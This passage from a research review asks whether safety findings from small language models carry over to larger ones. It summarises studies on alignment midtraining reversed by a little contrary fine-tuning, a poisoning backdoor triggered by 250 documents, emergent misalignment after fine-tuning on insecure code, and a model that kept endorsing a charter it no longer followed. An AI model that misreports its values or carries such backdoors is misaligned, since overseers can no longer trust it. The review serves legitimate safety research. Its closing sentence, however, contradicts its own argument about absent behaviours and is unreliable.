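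The follow-up changed several things besides scale, so it can't isolate the effect of scale. OpenAI used 340 million tokens of synthetic text, about a sixteenth of the amount in the earlier study, and followed it with reinforcement learning. Adding the documents late is less likely to explain the difference in results, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit when they added theirs only during the last tenth of base training. The clearest lesson is that a test built from the training scenarios can make the benefit look much broader than it is. The effect was visible on questions that closely resembled the synthetic documents and faded on tasks that didn't.

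The assistant's character can also affect whether values learned in pretraining appear later. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. The comments read as if the future assistant were judging the preceding text by a written set of principles. On moral dilemmas, the comments gave a clear advantage only when the model was later trained as an assistant on answers written in the same character. Much of the advantage disappeared when it was trained on ordinary answers to the same requests. Researchers can't observe this dependence in a story model that is never trained as an assistant.

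### A small amount of later training can reverse an effect

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how little training it can take to override an earlier influence. Its experiments use an invented world in which a dispatcher picks one of five ships for a trading run, either by following a charter with seven rules or by simply maximizing profit. Because the world is fictional, ordinary pretraining text contains no hint of which is right.

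GLM-4.5-Air, a model with roughly 110 billion parameters, was first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. It was then fine-tuned on 8,192 decisions for which the charter and profit gave the same answer. In later tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the fine-tuning decisions, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. The drop was smaller in the reverse experiment. A model trained on documents about profit chose the most profitable ship 92% of the time, but 46% of the time when 2% of the fine-tuning decisions favoured the charter.

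The result is less strange than the 2% figure makes it sound, because the other 98% of the decisions gave the model no reason to prefer either motive. All the decisions that could distinguish the two motives favoured the same one. A few informative examples also changed the behaviour of the models trained on letter strings, which faced a similar ambiguity. Even so, developers can't expect their fine-tuning data to be free of such examples. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which a tenth of the decisions favoured the charter and another tenth favoured profit, and this weakened both motives learned in midtraining.

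In conversation, the model that now favoured profit still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who checked its values by asking about them would have missed the change. The effect of the documents about the charter also depended on the fine-tuning method. In a model with 26 billion parameters, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

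Most of the removal experiments on tiny models did not include assistant training, so they could not have detected a reversal like this.

### When size changes the effect

Some effects change little as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They included 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data that were designed to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents, but they saw no successful attack with 100.

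The result carried over to the larger models as a number of documents, but not as a percentage of training data. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest, because larger models were trained on more text. A researcher who studied only the smallest model and assumed a constant percentage would have predicted that the largest needed about 5,400 documents. Nobody could tell from the smallest model alone which quantity would stay constant, so Souly and colleagues had to train several sizes. They studied only simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and did not test whether the attack survives realistic assistant training.

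Emergent misalignment changes much more with model size. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) measures the effect as the difference between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the same model fine-tuned on secure code. Of 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, only two, with 235 and 671 billion, showed a significant effect in both runs. The smallest models showed none. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67.

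That correlation means size accounts for about 45% of the variation (0.67²). A version of the 671-billion-parameter model without assistant training showed a significant effect in only one of its two runs. The training data matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after fine-tuning on medical data, but never after fine-tuning on insecure code. The problem therefore doesn't begin at a single size. The effect also tended to appear late in fine-tuning, when the model had already learned most of the coding task, so even a large model can seem safe if the experiment is short.

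Minder and colleagues found that a benefit can also be easy to miss in smaller models. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion, so neither size was tiny. They compared adding the assistant's comments from the start of pretraining with adding them only near the end. In dilemmas involving AI risks, starting early gave an advantage of about 4 percentage points in the smaller setting and 19 in the larger. If they had trained only the smaller models, they might reasonably have concluded that timing made little difference to these choices. The comparison has only two settings, and model size and training data increased together, so it can't show which of them caused the larger advantage.

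### Failures of transfer that come from the settings

Small and large models can give different results for reasons other than size. AI developers often train small models on several candidate corpora and use the best corpus for a large run. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, tested this practice with 23 corpora. They ranked the corpora by the loss of a 125-million-parameter model, then compared the ranking with that of a one-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each corpus.

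With a common learning rate for the small model, 3 × 10⁻⁴, the two rankings disagreed badly. Part of the trouble was visible without a large model at all. A slight change in the small model's learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same corpus. Wang and colleagues explain this by looking at a single training step, which changes the loss on test text by approximately:

−η × (g_test · g_train) + (η² / 2) × curvature

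Here η is the learning rate, and each g is the gradient of the loss on that text. The product of the gradients is large when training on either the training text or the test text would move the parameters in the same direction, so it measures how useful the training text is. The curvature term depends on how the gradient changes as the parameters move. It shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so at very low rates the ranking depends on how useful the text is.

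When Wang and colleagues lowered the small model's learning rate to 10⁻⁵, the rank correlation with the larger model rose above 0.95. A model trained this slowly predicts text poorly, but its losses can still rank the corpora correctly. The result supports the premise that the same cause operates at both scales, at least for loss and an eightfold difference in size. It also shows that researchers should vary a tiny model's training settings before blaming a failed prediction on the model's size.

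*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), a position paper, is more optimistic. It argues that safety methods developed on small models reliably work on much larger ones. Its main evidence concerns steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the work it cites, researchers found these vectors in models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and translated them for use in larger models. Across seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, the translated vectors typically came within 5 to 10% of the success of vectors found directly in the larger model.

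This is good evidence that related models can represent some behaviours in corresponding ways. But the translation requires access to both models, and the small ones were ordinary language models trained on real text. The evidence does not show that a direction found in a model trained on board games or invented biographies has any counterpart in a commercial model.

### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

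Even when two models behave alike, researchers may disagree about whether they work in the same way. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which parts of two models can correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Development:** they appear after a similar amount of training.
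- **Relations:** they work with other parts of the model in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they have a similar geometry in the parameters or activations.

Trott tried out the proposal on attention heads that look back at the immediately preceding token. The models came from Pythia, a family of openly available models trained on the same data, and had 14 to 410 million parameters. For each size there were nine versions with different random seeds. The score of a head is the average share of its attention that goes from each token to the one before:

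score = (attention from token 2 to 1 + attention from token 3 to 2 + …) / (number of tokens − 1)

Strong heads of this kind developed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, in every model size and nearly every seed. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more sharply. The position of these heads was much less predictable. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A finding about when such a head develops is therefore more likely to apply to another model than one about where it develops.

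One objection is that these heads are very simple and the models very similar. Trott replies that the case is meant as a lower bound, because if researchers couldn't generalize here, they could hardly expect to elsewhere. That is a fair defence of the proposal as a set of categories, but success in an easy case is weak evidence that a mechanism for deception would be similar in two models.

Another objection is that automated tools may soon analyse each new model directly, so nobody would need to generalize from one to another. Trott answers that researchers would still need a way to describe how the models differ. A more practical answer is that researchers use tiny models to test whether analysis tools work, and automated tools require that test as much as any other.

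Critics could also say that only function matters. Trott agrees that function is the only thing two mechanisms must share, but argues that similar timing or position gives more confidence that they are the same. The study's evidence about function is weak, because it measured where the heads attended and not what the model used them for. The bracket experiments showed that a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its function.

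The last practical difficulty is that developers rarely release several versions of a model trained with different random seeds. Trott accepts that this makes generalization hard to study, though no less important. Researchers with small budgets can help fill this gap by training as many versions of a tiny model as they need for a comparison.

### How the construction of a test model affects the result

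Interpretability researchers often test their tools on a model organism, a model they have deliberately trained to have some unusual behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says that such shared test cases let researchers check one another's results, but warns that a focus on small toy models could favour methods that fail in more realistic settings.

Newer evidence supports the warning in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and extends it beyond model size. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained three harmless quirks into models with about one billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often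 with each method. This produced 61 models, and they made 96 more by distillation, which here meant training a fresh model on text written by a model that already had the quirk.

One tool tested was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Using it, an investigator who didn't know the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The success rate also depended on how the original model had learned the quirk, and was 5.6% for distilled copies of models that had learned it by DPO. No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret, since the ranking changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

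A tool's score on one model organism therefore depends partly on how that model was made. The same caution applies to tests on Othello-GPT or a single story model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways, including distilled ones, and reporting how strongly each model shows the behaviour. Their models were small and had harmless quirks, so the experiment can't show how well the tools would detect a hidden tendency to deceive.

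### Which claims carry over best

Some conclusions need much less support from the transfer argument than others. The table puts them in order, with the safest first:

| Type of claim | Example from tiny models |
|---|---|
| A counterexample to a universal claim | Maze models found valid paths after writing irrelevant steps, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the steps were meaningful. |
| A method that fails even in easy conditions | A sparse autoencoder recovered known directions poorly, although the data matched its assumptions. |
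| A direction of effect, with a trend across sizes | Less unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the model as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. |
| An exact number | Models stored about 2 bits of biographical knowledge per parameter. |
| The absence of a behaviour | Models trained on letter strings could not recombine two familiar operations. |

One tiny model can refute a claim about every language model, so a counterexample needs almost no argument that the result carries over to real models. But the claim could still be true of every model people actually use.

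A method's failure in easy conditions carries over if real conditions are at least as hard for it. Small models don't always provide the easier conditions. Baines and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter model on documents about their invented world, and its behaviour did not change at any dose they tried, although midtraining steered the larger models. The small model was a harder case for this method, perhaps because it was less able to apply what it had read. It also received at most 50 million tokens, far fewer than some of the larger models. The sparse autoencoder is a better example of a failure that carries over, because the researchers knew exactly why its task was easy.

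Whether the direction of an effect carries over depends on all three premises. A trend across several model sizes gives some evidence about the effect of scale, but not about the effects of later training or of features missing from the data. An exact number depends on even more, because it can change with any detail of the training recipe or the measurement, as estimates of a model's capacity do. The figure of 250 poisoned documents is more trustworthy across sizes because Souly and colleagues measured the effect at four sizes, but a more complicated attack could need a different number.

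Findings that a behaviour is absent carry over least well. König and colleagues note that if a behaviour emerges only above a certain scale, researchers can't study it in smaller models. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that a model may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in a sparse autoencoder or other simplified stand-in for it. A tiny model is an even more distant stand-in, since its parameters and training data both differ from the real model's. If it never deceives anyone, it is probably incapable of deception.
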